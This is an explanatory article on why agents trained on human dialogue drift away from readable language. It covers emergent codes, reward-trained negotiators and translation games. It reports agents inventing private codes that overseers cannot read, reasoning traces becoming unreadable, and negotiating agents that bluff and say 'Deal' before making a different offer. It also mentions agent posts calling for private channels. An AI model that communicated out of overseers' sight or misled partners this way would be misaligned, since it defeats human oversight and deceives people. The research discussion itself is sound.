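# Agents that can talk with people without using a readable language: the limits of training on human dialogue

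## Background: imitation, reward and three places where a model uses language

A language model is a program that writes text one word at a time by giving a probability to every word that could come next. Developers make it conversational by training it to imitate recorded human dialogue, which teaches it to sound like a person. Often they then train it further to succeed at some task. Success depends on whether the model's words help complete the task, and words can help two machines do that without meaning anything to a human reader.

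Suppose an airline uses one model to chat with customers and another to search for seats. The first model writes to a customer, in good English, that the 9.40 flight has room but no window seats. It sends "@R940-w" to the second model. The customer could not understand that string, and the airline's staff could not either until somebody worked out the code.

The airline is imaginary, but *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in real agents, meaning language models that can take actions as well as write. The agents worked in pairs. One could see the symptoms of a fictional alien and treat it, while the other held the list of treatments, so they had to talk, and every character used up a second. The agents kept writing English when they had 2,000 seconds a round, but often invented codes when they had 150 seconds and a chance to confer between rounds.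 In one run, agents built on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 used "@L12gA" to mean "sound a gentle tone near all six faces of the creature for twelve seconds, starting from the left, then let it fade". That pair succeeded in only a third of its rounds. A pair built on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which wrote "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" for the same instruction, succeeded in 80%, and the pairs that stuck to clipped English almost always failed. Nobody retrained the models. The codes developed from the agents' own record of earlier rounds, and models from the same two companies answer the public in ordinary English every day.

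A model of this kind uses language in three places: text for people, messages to other agents, and a reasoning trace (or chain of thought), which is the steps that many models write out for their own use before they answer. Training can shape the language in each place differently.

Text written for people most resembles the recorded conversations, so imitation affects it most directly. Its style can still change. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng discusses "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding agents. Deng built a translator for Claudish, and one example turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge."

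A message between agents succeeds if the partner does the right thing, and shorter messages save money. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) describes how free-form messages accumulate in a shared history that every later agent must process, which increases token use (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes).

The reasoning trace is the least controlled of the three. Sullivan and Koller (2026, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*) analyse a simple form of reward training in which a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so any trace that leads to the right answer scores the same, readable or not. One small model that they trained this way on school arithmetic produced a trace that mixed up the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Some researchers give up readability on purpose. *When LLMs Develop Languages* presents a method in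 which models invent compact notations for their own reasoning and keep the ones that yield correct answers in fewer tokens. Fluent chat replies are therefore weak evidence about what a model writes elsewhere.

### Learning to talk like the recordings

After the words "Would you like a cup of", a language model might give "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.1 over everything else. To write a message, the model draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

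Supervised dialogue training, or imitation, runs this machinery over conversations that people have already had. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the word the person actually used, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise it. The quantity that training minimises is the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ ln p(word | earlier words)

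If the person said "tea" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.6, the word adds 0.51 to the loss. If the model gave it 0.01, the word adds 4.61. Over many conversations, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so if people say "tea" 60% of the time in this position, the best model gives it a probability of 0.6. "Best" here means most like the people in the recordings, and the loss doesn't depend on whether anyone gets tea.

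Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average cross-entropy per word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. Researchers can also test text from another source by measuring its perplexity under a model that learned from human writing. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to test their agents' messages this way. The mean perplexity was about 320 with the loose budget and no conferring, and about 1,700 with the tight budget and conferring. Even 320 is high, presumably because GPT-2 had seen few terse reports about sick aliens. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a message is true, so "the cat is on the table" gets the same score whether or not there is a cat.

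### Two distances and an overlap score

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two sets of probabilities over the same words. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(word) · ln( P(word) / Q(word) )

It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on which distribution comes first. For example, a language might have two greetings that people use equally often, while a model comes to prefer one.

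| Model's probability of "hello" / "hi" | KL(human‖model) | KL(model‖human) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.9999 / 0.0001 | 3.91 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the human-first figure is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, and the model-first figure is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. As "hi" disappears from the model's speech, the human-first figure grows without limit, while the model-first figure never passes ln 2, about 0.69. If people instead say "hello" 9,999 times in 10,000 and the model uses both words equally, the figures in the last row trade places. So the human-first figure is large when a model stops using things people say, while a model that starts using things people hardly ever say gets a large model-first figure.

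Imitation minimises the human-first divergence, KL(human‖model), because cross-entropy equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data. Sullivan and Koller also put human language first when they define language drift, the movement of a model's output away from human language. By this definition, a model that always says "hello" can have arbitrarily large drift, even though it is speaking good English. Developers who penalise drift during reward training usually put the model first, because they can then estimate the penalty from text the model has just written. They use an earlier version of the model to stand in for human language.

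BLEU is cruder and needs no probabilities. It scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation written by a person. If the reference is "the boy threw the red ball" and the machine produces "the boy kicked the red ball", five of the machine's six words appear in the reference, and so do three of its five adjacent pairs ("the boy", "the red", "red ball"). BLEU calculates these fractions for runs of one, two, three and four words, usually pooled over a whole test set, then takes their geometric mean and lowers the score if the output is too short. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. BLEU can give a good paraphrase a low score, and it hardly reflects the change in meaning from "threw" to "kicked". It is used here in experiments where one agent must pass a translated sentence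 to another, because these have a human translation for comparison.

### Learning from what works

Reward training replaces the recording with a score. The model writes a message, something happens, and the training program makes that message more or less likely in future according to the result. A policy gradient is a rule for doing this, and the most common one in the early experiments was REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, use both kinds of training on a model that describes pictures, and their two loss functions are nearly identical:

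imitation: −Σ ln p(word of the human caption | earlier words, picture)

reward: −r · Σ ln p(word of the model's own message | earlier words, picture)

When the reward *r* is 1, the model is trained to imitate the message it has just written, as if a person had supplied it as the right answer. When *r* is −1, the update makes that message less likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "red hat" or "zib zib". If it writes "zib zib" and earns a reward of 1, one update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of "zib zib" from 50% to 73%. The same update would have favoured "red hat" if the model had tried that message instead, because nothing in the formula depends on whether a message is English.

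The rule also doesn't identify which utterances led to the reward. In a dialogue of several turns, the reward usually arrives only at the end. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, gave every utterance in a dialogue the same reward, whether or not it was useful. They averaged over 1,000 dialogues per update so that useful utterances would receive a higher average reward than useless ones.

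A model needs a partner to converse with during training. People are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use self-play, in which the partner is another model. The standard setting is the reference game, which descends from the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. A speaker sees a target picture and at least one distractor, and sends a message. A listener sees the same pictures without knowing which is the target, and must use the message to pick it out. In the 2020 experiment of Lazaridou and colleagues, both agents get the same reward, which is positive if the listener picks correctly and negative if not.

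The game separates knowing a language from using it. The same researchers had people play both parts, with the speaker restricted to captions that other people had already written for the target. When the speaker sent one of these captions at random, the listener found the target 92% of the time in easy pairs of pictures and 81% in hard ones. When the speaker could see the distractor and choose a caption to suit, the listener succeeded 100% and 97% of the time. (Each condition had only 50 rounds, so differences of a few points mean little.) A speaker who uses perfect English but ignores the purpose of the conversation therefore loses about a fifth of the hard games, and reward training is meant to close this gap.

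A joint listener learns together with the speaker, so the two can settle on any convention. A fixed listener learns beforehand, in this case from human captions, and then stays unchanged, so the speaker has to adapt to a listener that already responds to English.

### Agents that began with no language

Researchers turned to human dialogue partly because they were disappointed with agents trained from scratch. Around 2017, many researchers gave agents symbols that initially had no meaning, hoping the agents would develop something like human language because they needed it. The agents did learn to communicate. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had a speaker send a single symbol to tell a listener which of two photographs was the target. The photographs showed 463 kinds of object. After 50,000 training games, the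 pairs succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, but one type of speaker used only two symbols, even with 100 available. The researchers thought these two might roughly stand for living and non-living things, and that the agents' symbols more generally captured concepts.

A later replication makes that reading hard to defend. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes how Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the same game and then tested them on blobs of random noise. The agents did nearly as well on the noise, which contains no animals, as on photographs. They probably used the symbols to compare shallow visual properties of the two images, such as brightness, which is all the game required.

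Kottur and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a human-like code does appear. They used 64 objects that varied in shape, colour and style, with four possible values for each. One agent had to find out two attributes of an object that only the other could see, in two rounds of question and answer. In every version the agents reached 100% on the objects they had trained with. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and named each whole object with an arbitrary pair of symbols. On objects new to the pair, this code got both attributes right 25.6% of the time. Cutting the vocabularies to 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols, one for each attribute and value, raised the figure only to 38.5%. The agents came to use one symbol consistently for one attribute or value only when the researchers ruled out easier codes by allowing just 4 answer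 symbols and erasing the answering agent's memory between rounds. Success on new objects then rose to 74.4%. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* reports a similar problem, in which agents often invented languages without the compositional structure the researchers wanted, meaning reusable parts that combine into larger meanings.

Lazaridou and colleagues had already tried one remedy in the photograph experiment. They had the speaker alternate between playing the game and learning the ordinary names of 100 kinds of object. When they then showed people the speaker's word and the two pictures, people chose the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of those pictures did not clearly show anything the speaker had learned to name, so it had to use the names it knew for other things. For example, it used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that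 pair chose the right picture.

*On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared training agents to imitate human language before self-play with doing so afterwards, in one game with symbolic objects and one with photographs and English captions. Imitation first worked better in both games, and the best results came from using all the human data before self-play began. A simplified version of the symbolic game suggests one reason. Agents that first learned human words for some of the objects made sensible guesses about unseen words during self-play, whereas for agents that had already invented their own code, the human examples corrected only the words they covered.

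By 2020, there was a good case for starting with human language and adding the reward afterwards. Lazaridou and Baroni identified the main difficulty, which is that the task keeps pushing the agents' messages away from the language they started with. This problem had already appeared in a negotiation experiment three years earlier.

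## Imitating human dialogue, then training for the goal: the negotiation experiment of 2017

In June 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal?*, which describes a program that learned to negotiate in English. They trained a small neural network to imitate human negotiators, then rewarded it for getting good deals.

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and have to divide it. Each player has private values for the objects, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. In one game there was a book, a hat and three balls. One player valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing, while the other valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The players exchange typed messages until one of them marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters the split. Both get zero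 if their entries conflict or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns.

The researchers hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and collected 5,808 dialogues. A typical dialogue had six or seven turns of seven or eight words. The players reached a deal in 80.1% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 on average, counting dialogues without a deal as zero.

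### A fluent negotiator that gives in too easily

The first stage is supervised dialogue training, with one addition to the loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(word | earlier words, own values) − 0.5 · Σ ln p(entry in the split | whole dialogue, own values)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, except that the model is also given what the objects are worth to its side. The second term trains the part of the network that takes the finished conversation as input and outputs the split. Each dialogue gave two training examples, one from each player's point of view, and the model learned to predict both players' words.

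The resulting model, which I will call the imitator, wrote good English, partly because it copied. When it negotiated with itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data, and nearly all the new ones were fluent. But it bargained poorly, scoring 4.7 on average against people, who scored 5.8. In *Deal of No Deal?*, his slides for a talk on the work, Lewis gives the example of an opponent who says "I'll take everything" and the imitator replying "Sounds good to me!"

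One reason is that there are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make another one, so any particular acceptance tends to be more probable than any particular counter-offer. The sampling method can make this worse. Suppose the model gives "deal" a probability of 0.4 as its next word, and 0.2 to each of three words that begin a counter-offer. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which means squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. "Deal" then comes up 57% of the time. The pay may also have mattered. Workers got 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximal score, so they lost very little by quickly taking a mediocre deal, and the imitator learned from those deals too.

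### Practice against a frozen copy

In the second stage, the researchers took two copies of the imitator. They kept training one, the learner, and froze the other as its opponent. In each practice game, the two took turns until one produced the marker that ends the dialogue. Both then entered a split, and the learner's reward was the value of its share, or zero if the entries conflicted.

The training program subtracts the running average of earlier rewards from the learner's score, so the words that led to a worse-than-average deal get negative credit. It then multiplies each word's credit by 0.95 for every word that came later in the dialogue. If the average so far is 6 and the learner scores 8, its last word gets a credit of 2, and a word 20 places earlier gets 0.72. REINFORCE applies these credits to every word the learner wrote in that game, whether or not the word helped.

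After every four reward updates, the researchers made one supervised update on 16 examples of human dialogue. Each reward update followed a single practice game, so the learner trained on about four times as many human examples as games of its own. It played 4,086 games in all.

According to Facebook's announcement, imitation teaches the model how language maps to meaning, and the reward helps it decide what to say. The training rule doesn't enforce this division, because the same weights determine both what the model offers and how it words the offer, and the reward affects every word. Two members of the team, Yarats and Lewis, acknowledged the problem later that year in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017). They wrote that a model in self-play can earn a high reward by finding "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" absent from its training data.

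Lewis and colleagues froze the opponent because, when they updated both agents, the language diverged from human language. In an example from the talk slides, one agent writes "i can i i everything else" and the other writes "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" to the end of the line. The frozen imitator guards against this in the same way as the fixed listener in the picture games.

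### Planning by simulated dialogue

The paper's other method, dialogue rollouts, changes how the model picks its next message without changing its weights. The model drafts ten candidate messages. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both players' lines, since it learned to predict both. It then calculates how many points each ending would bring and reduces that figure if the players might enter conflicting splits. It sends the candidate with the highest average.

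In an example from Lewis's slides, the opponent offers one book and wants everything else. Accepting is worth 2 points. Replying "No way, I need all 3 hats" leads to 9 points in one simulated future and 6 in another, an average of 7.5, so the model refuses. The imitator might have accepted, even though it has the same weights and could have run the same simulation.

### Better against the imitator, worse against people

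The researchers tested four agents on new scenarios, first against the imitator and then against people. They told these people that their opponents were human. A failed negotiation scores zero, except in the last column.

| Agent | Score against imitator | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached | Score in completed deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
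| Reward training | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reward training worked very well against the opponent the agent had practised on, but it lowered the agent's score against people. The deals it completed with people were slightly better, at 6.4 points compared with 6.2 for the imitator, but there were fewer of them. If people had accepted its deals as often as they accepted the imitator's, the reward-trained agent would have averaged 4.9 points.

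In negotiations with humans, the imitator did better than both reward-trained agents on the reward used in training, the agent's own score with zero for no deal. Only the agent that planned without reward training scored higher. Lewis and colleagues write that their reward-trained agents outperform the imitator, and this is true if one counts only completed deals or compares each agent's score with its opponents'. The agent that combined reward training with planning beat its human partners by 0.4 points on average, while the imitator lost to its partners by 1.1.

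The researchers explain that the imitator gives in when an opponent keeps making the same demand, so the learner learned to repeat itself. People would often rather take nothing than give in. In one conversation on Lewis's slides, the learner sends "I will take the balls and hat" four times, and the human asks "Are you reading what I am saying?" before walking away. In completed deals, reward training raised the learner's score by 1.7 points against the imitator and 0.2 against people, which suggests that the learner had mostly found a weakness in the imitator.

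This result was not inevitable. Lewis's slides describe the method as sensitive to its settings. When Yarats and Lewis tested a more carefully tuned network of the same kind on people, reward training raised its score from 5.30 to 6.01. People rated the quality of its language 3.56 out of 5 before reward training and 3.52 after, compared with 3.85 for other people. So reward training could improve an agent's score with people, and the precautions could keep its English readable.

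The 2017 agent's perplexity on people's messages in the test set rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which means that the typical probability it gave to the word a person actually used fell by about 7%. Lewis and colleagues point out that this needn't mean its English got worse, as it may reflect different decisions about what to say. An agent that has learned to hold out will predict "ok deal" less often, which raises its perplexity on people who say it, even if its English is just as good.

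A second measure in the paper supports their caution. The researchers ranked 2,083 human messages by each agent's preferences and recorded the position of the message a person had actually sent. Its average rank was 521.8 for the imitator, 517.6 for the reward-trained agent and 844.1 for the planning agent. Reward training therefore made no real difference on this measure. The planning agent has the imitator's weights and writes its candidate messages in the imitator's English, so its difference in rank must come from which messages it prefers.

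An agent can write fluent English and still change how a word is used. The agent that combined both methods sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a different offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and the partner seldom goes on bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned this pattern and was using the opening to get its own offer accepted. Such a message is grammatical and might barely affect perplexity, but the partner can no longer take "deal" to mean that there is a deal. The agents also learned to bluff by asking for objects that were worthless to them and later giving these up as a concession.

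### The secret language in the newspapers

The paper mentions the divergence from English only in passing. On 20 June 2017, The Atlantic published a longer transcript of a conversation between two agents, Bob and Alice. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduced it with a linguist's comments. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal.

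*How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) traces the press coverage that followed. On 14 July, the design website Co.Design quoted Bob and Alice and correctly reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English. Two weeks later, other websites took the exchange from that article and compared it to the film *The Terminator*. News agencies then covered the story, and the Independent announced that Facebook's robots had been "shut down". One agency placed the event a few days after a public quarrel about AI between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in late July. In fact, the paper had come out in June and already included the remedy.

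Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said the team wanted bots that could talk with people, so it stopped the experiments where the bots weren't using English as people do and added techniques to correct this. His colleague Dhruv Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a post on 31 July.

It is harder to say whether the agents had invented a language. Lewis told Snopes that in some sense they had a simple one. Batra's analogy was somebody saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) even translates one of Bob's lines as "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

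The transcript gives little support to such a simple code. Some of Alice's messages repeat "to me" eight times, though the game never has more than seven objects. Several break off halfway through the phrase, as if they had hit a length limit, and one of Bob's consists of the letter "i" and a row of full stops. The occasional deals aren't good evidence of a code either, because two agents that had fallen into a habitual split could reach deals whatever they wrote. To test for a code, somebody would have to change the number of repetitions and see whether the other agent's choice changed.

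Kahn interviewed Batra about a similar scare over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some posts called for private channels. Batra thought that people were again reading intentions into something with a mechanical explanation. But the mechanism was probably different. The 2017 agents drifted because a reward was changing their weights. The Moltbook agents were finished models, and Kahn thought they were reproducing the kinds of things people say and write in science fiction. Batra noted that their training data no doubt included the news coverage of Bob and Alice.

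### Why the English needed continued support

Snopes quotes Batra's explanation of the drift from Co.Design: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." The program did what the researchers had specified, although Co.Design described the drift as a programming mistake. Imitation produces weights that generate English. In the second stage, training for the reward can change any weight that affects the score, and the imitation loss has no further influence unless somebody keeps applying it. The first limit of training on human dialogue is that it teaches a model how people talk but doesn't ensure that the model keeps talking that way when it is trained for a later objective.

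An experiment at Stanford showed that a frozen opponent was not enough to keep the agent's behaviour human without continued imitation. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, ran the Facebook team's code without the supervised updates in the second stage. People who had negotiated with each agent rated whether it had shown reasonable human behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 5. The imitator was rated 3.8. After training for its own negotiation score, the agent was rated 1.7, and the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal fell from 70% to 33%. The retrained agent usually chose an offer and kept repeating one sentence, such as "i need the ball".

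The reward mattered too. When He and colleagues rewarded equal outcomes in the same game, the agent made reasonable offers that people mostly accepted at once. It scored 3.2 for human-like behaviour and reached a deal 79% of the time. This reward gave the agent less reason to behave strangely, but when it was used in a second game about haggling over second-hand goods, the agent used only a handful of stock sentences.

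The best evidence on the other side comes from a much larger model. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play the Facebook game against itself, with no human negotiations to imitate and no frozen opponent. After each round of 500 games, they trained the model to imitate its own dialogues that had scored above average. Ten rounds raised its score against people from 0.8 to 4.9, and it still wrote English that people could negotiate in. Its messages also became more honest and consistent. As judged by GPT-4, the share that misstated the model's values, proposed impossible splits or contradicted an earlier agreement fell from 27% to 6%.

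Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt to itself, or that better language models resist drift. Both explanations seem plausible, but neither is a safeguard against drift. GPT-3.5 also had an easier way to improve than inventing a code. At first it reached a deal in only 13% of its games with people, largely because it broke the rules or made up objects. Almost all of its later gain came from completing more deals, and its score among completed deals with people did not rise with further training. Its language still changed somewhat, as its vocabulary shrank and its dialogues became shorter.

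Developers still use the two-stage procedure for negotiation, but they now start from general chat models. The procedure can produce strong bargainers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model that earned more than twice the reward of much larger ones, including a version of GPT-5.4. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Tabacof and Joglekar trained seller models of several sizes against frozen buyer models, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

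Most of their sellers improved, but one small model, trained with an especially high learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each update), had problems similar to those Lewis and colleagues had seen. In 91.6% of its turns, fragments of the code it used to submit offers appeared in the sentences meant for the buyer, and more than half of its turns began with "I appreciate". Its average score still rose, mainly because of its gain against a GPT buyer from the same family as the buyers it had trained against. The gain was much smaller against Anthropic's Claude.

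## Why training for success changes the language

Batra remarked that nothing rewarded the 2017 agents for sticking to English. That explains why they could stop using it, but not why training would make them stop. Even a game with two objects and two words shows how this happens.

A speaker sees either a hat or a ball and says "hat" or "ball". A listener hears the word and picks an object. Both agents earn 1 if the listener picks the object that the speaker saw, and 0 otherwise. Let *s* be the probability that the speaker uses the English word, and *l* the probability that the listener reads a word the English way. The listener picks correctly if both agents follow English, and also if both reverse it, because the two reversals cancel out. The probability of success is therefore

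J = sl + (1 − s)(1 − l)

A developer who looks only at the score can't distinguish a pair that speaks perfect English (s = l = 1) from a pair that says "ball" for every hat and "hat" for every ball (s = l = 0), because both pairs score 1.

Reward training moves *s* in whichever direction raises J, and the slope is

dJ/ds = l − (1 − l) = 2l − 1

The speaker's own English doesn't appear in this formula. If imitation leaves the listener with l = 0.9, the slope is +0.8 and training strengthens the speaker's English. If it leaves the listener with l = 0.4, the slope is −0.2 and training makes the speaker say "ball" for hats more and more often, however good its English was at the start. With that listener, a speaker with perfect English succeeds 40% of the time and a fully reversed one 60%, so the reversal improves the score. But a person reads both words the English way (l = 1), so the reversed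 speaker never succeeds with a person.

With more than two words, the best word for an object is the one that makes this listener most likely to pick that object, so the threshold is no longer one half. If the listener picks the hat 65% of the time on hearing "hat" and 70% of the time on hearing "shoe", training moves the speaker towards "shoe". A frozen partner, like the one in the negotiation experiment, therefore keeps a speaker using English only where the partner responds best to the English word.

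### When both agents learn

The listener usually learns too, and its slope has the same form, dJ/dl = 2s − 1. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) works out where such a pair ends up. If u = s − ½ and v = l − ½ are the agents' distances from guessing, then J = ½ + 2uv. When both agents learn at the same speed, *u* changes at the rate 2v and *v* at the rate 2u, so the difference between them shrinks while their sum grows exponentially, keeping its initial sign. The pair therefore settles on English if s + l starts above 1, and on the reversal if it starts below 1.

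| Speaker's English at the start (s) | Listener's English at the start (l) | Speaker's result if the listener is fixed | Result if both learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | English | English |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Reversed | English |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Reversed | Reversed |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | English | Reversed |

In the second row, the listener learns English from the speaker before it can degrade the speaker's English. In the last row, the listener starts with better-than-chance English but loses it because the speaker's English was worse. Joint training can therefore improve a weak partner's English as well as degrade a good partner's.

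Jacob and colleagues also looked for this co-adaptation in a computer strategy game, where an instructor sends English commands and an executor moves the units. Both agents first imitated people who had played 5,392 games in these roles. The instructor could choose only from the 500 commands people had used most often, so its messages were always well-formed English. Training both agents to win raised their success rate from 30.3% to 65.7%. When the researchers paired the trained executor with the original instructor, which still used the commands as people did, the rate was only 48.4%. Some of that gap must come from the original instructor's poorer strategy rather than from misunderstanding.

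The executor's actions are more direct evidence. When the researchers gave it commands to build particular units, it sometimes built different ones, and one of the larger shifts in meaning was from "swordman" to "spearman". Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so a pair that misread the order tended to do better, and training rewarded the misreading. Checking the grammar of the messages would not have detected this.

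The researchers reduced the problem by pairing one executor with three instructors, each playing a version of the game with different unit strengths. That executor won 60.7% of its games with the original instructor, and its tendency to build the wrong unit, summed over all unit types, fell by a third. A misreading that helps in one version of the game may lose in another, so it is harder for the executor to adopt one instructor's private meanings.

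Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, give a more general account of what a jointly trained pair optimises. They consider a game in which the listener must reconstruct an object X from a message M, and show that the loss splits into two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + average KL(best possible reading ‖ this listener's reading)

The first part is how uncertain an ideal listener who knew all the speaker's habits would still be about the object. It is zero when every message picks out a single object, whatever words the message contains. The second part measures how far the actual listener is from that ideal one. Both parts are zero for the reversed pair in the hat-and-ball game, because neither depends on how people use the words.

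The second part also makes the speaker adapt to the quirks of one listener. Rita and colleagues trained agents without any human language on 4,000 objects out of a possible million, each with six attributes. They then taught each speaker's language to a new listener and tested it on new objects. When the speaker had learned alongside one continuously trained listener, as is usual, the new listener got 58% of the attributes right. The score rose to 95% when the researchers instead replaced the listener after every update to the speaker and stopped training each replacement before it began to memorise the training objects. So the usual speakers had been adapting to a listener that had memorised its training objects, which made their language worse at describing new ones.

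This tendency remains even when agents start from human language. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents on the same image captions and found that agents still did slightly better with their own partners than with other agents. Most rounds of self-play also made the agents worse at the human language until they recovered in another round of imitation.

### Lost grammar and free repetition

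Some parts of a language disappear because they make no difference to the reward. If a listener gives the same answer to "is it a cat?" and "is cat?", both questions earn the same reward, so training on that reward doesn't preserve "it" and "a". *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair of questions as its example of structural drift, the loss of grammar.

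A zero slope alone wouldn't remove the words, but other pressures can. The same weights produce every word, so an update that makes "cat" more likely can also change the probability of "it". Many experiments also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable word choice that keeps the agent trying new messages. Where the task reward is the same for every option, that bonus pushes the agent towards choosing at random. The distinction between permitting drift and causing it also applies to reasoning traces. Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only the final answer sets no limit on drift, but they find that drift mainly occurs when the task is new to the model.

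Repetition can help the listener, and training usually doesn't penalize the speaker for it. People shorten the words they use most, presumably to save effort, but a program has no reason to be brief unless a developer penalizes long messages. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained speakers from scratch to name 1,000 items, some much more common than others, in messages of up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages averaged 29.40 symbols, weighted by how often each item came up. On the same measure, the 1,000 most common English words average 3.68, and the shortest possible code would average 2.29. The agents gave the most frequent items the longest messages, the reverse of human practice, and often filled them with one repeated symbol.

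Chaabouni and colleagues traced the long messages to the listener. Speakers did not tend to produce long messages before training, but even untrained listeners produced more distinct internal responses to long, repetitive messages than to English words or the shortest code. Long messages are therefore easier for the listener to tell apart. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the average message fell to 7.22 symbols and frequent items got the shorter messages, though fewer training runs succeeded.

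### A translation game with English in the middle

All these pressures can act on the same sentence. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game to measure the result. One agent translates a French sentence into English. A second agent sees only the English and translates it into German. Both first learned from human translations of TED talks, then trained together on captions for about 30,000 photographs, each with French, English and German versions.

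In this second stage, the German translator kept learning to imitate the human German captions, now from the English messages it received. The English translator learned by REINFORCE, and its reward was the log probability that the German translator gave to the human German caption. Neither agent trained on the human English captions, which the researchers kept for testing.

Those captions make the design useful because they give researchers a human English version of what the first agent has to say. A negotiation has no such reference, so a strange message might be bad English or a new bargaining tactic. In the translation game, the French sentence fixes the content, so researchers can use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, to score the German for success at the task and the English for drift. The German has little room to drift because the second agent is still imitating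 human German.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translator only, English translator frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, with no constraint on the English | 12.38 | 24.51 |

With both agents learning, the German improved by 8.2 BLEU points while the English lost more than half its score. The English was garbled, not just harmlessly paraphrased in ways that lower BLEU. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second agent turned this into good German about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table, although the English doesn't mention a man.

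In one trained pair of agents, the word "punk" had come to mean "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The first agent used it in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child". For a child sitting on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second agent produced exactly the human German caption. As in the two-word game, the partner understood the message, but an English reader would misunderstand it, and here it happened with a real vocabulary.

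The first agent's grammar also got worse, and it lost mainly the words that the German translator could do without. On a separate test with sentences from the talks, Lee and colleagues checked how often the agent produced a word that appeared in the human translation. It reproduced "to" 22% of the time, compared with 55% for a version that was also rewarded for fluency. For nouns, the two versions were nearly equal, at 38% and 39%.

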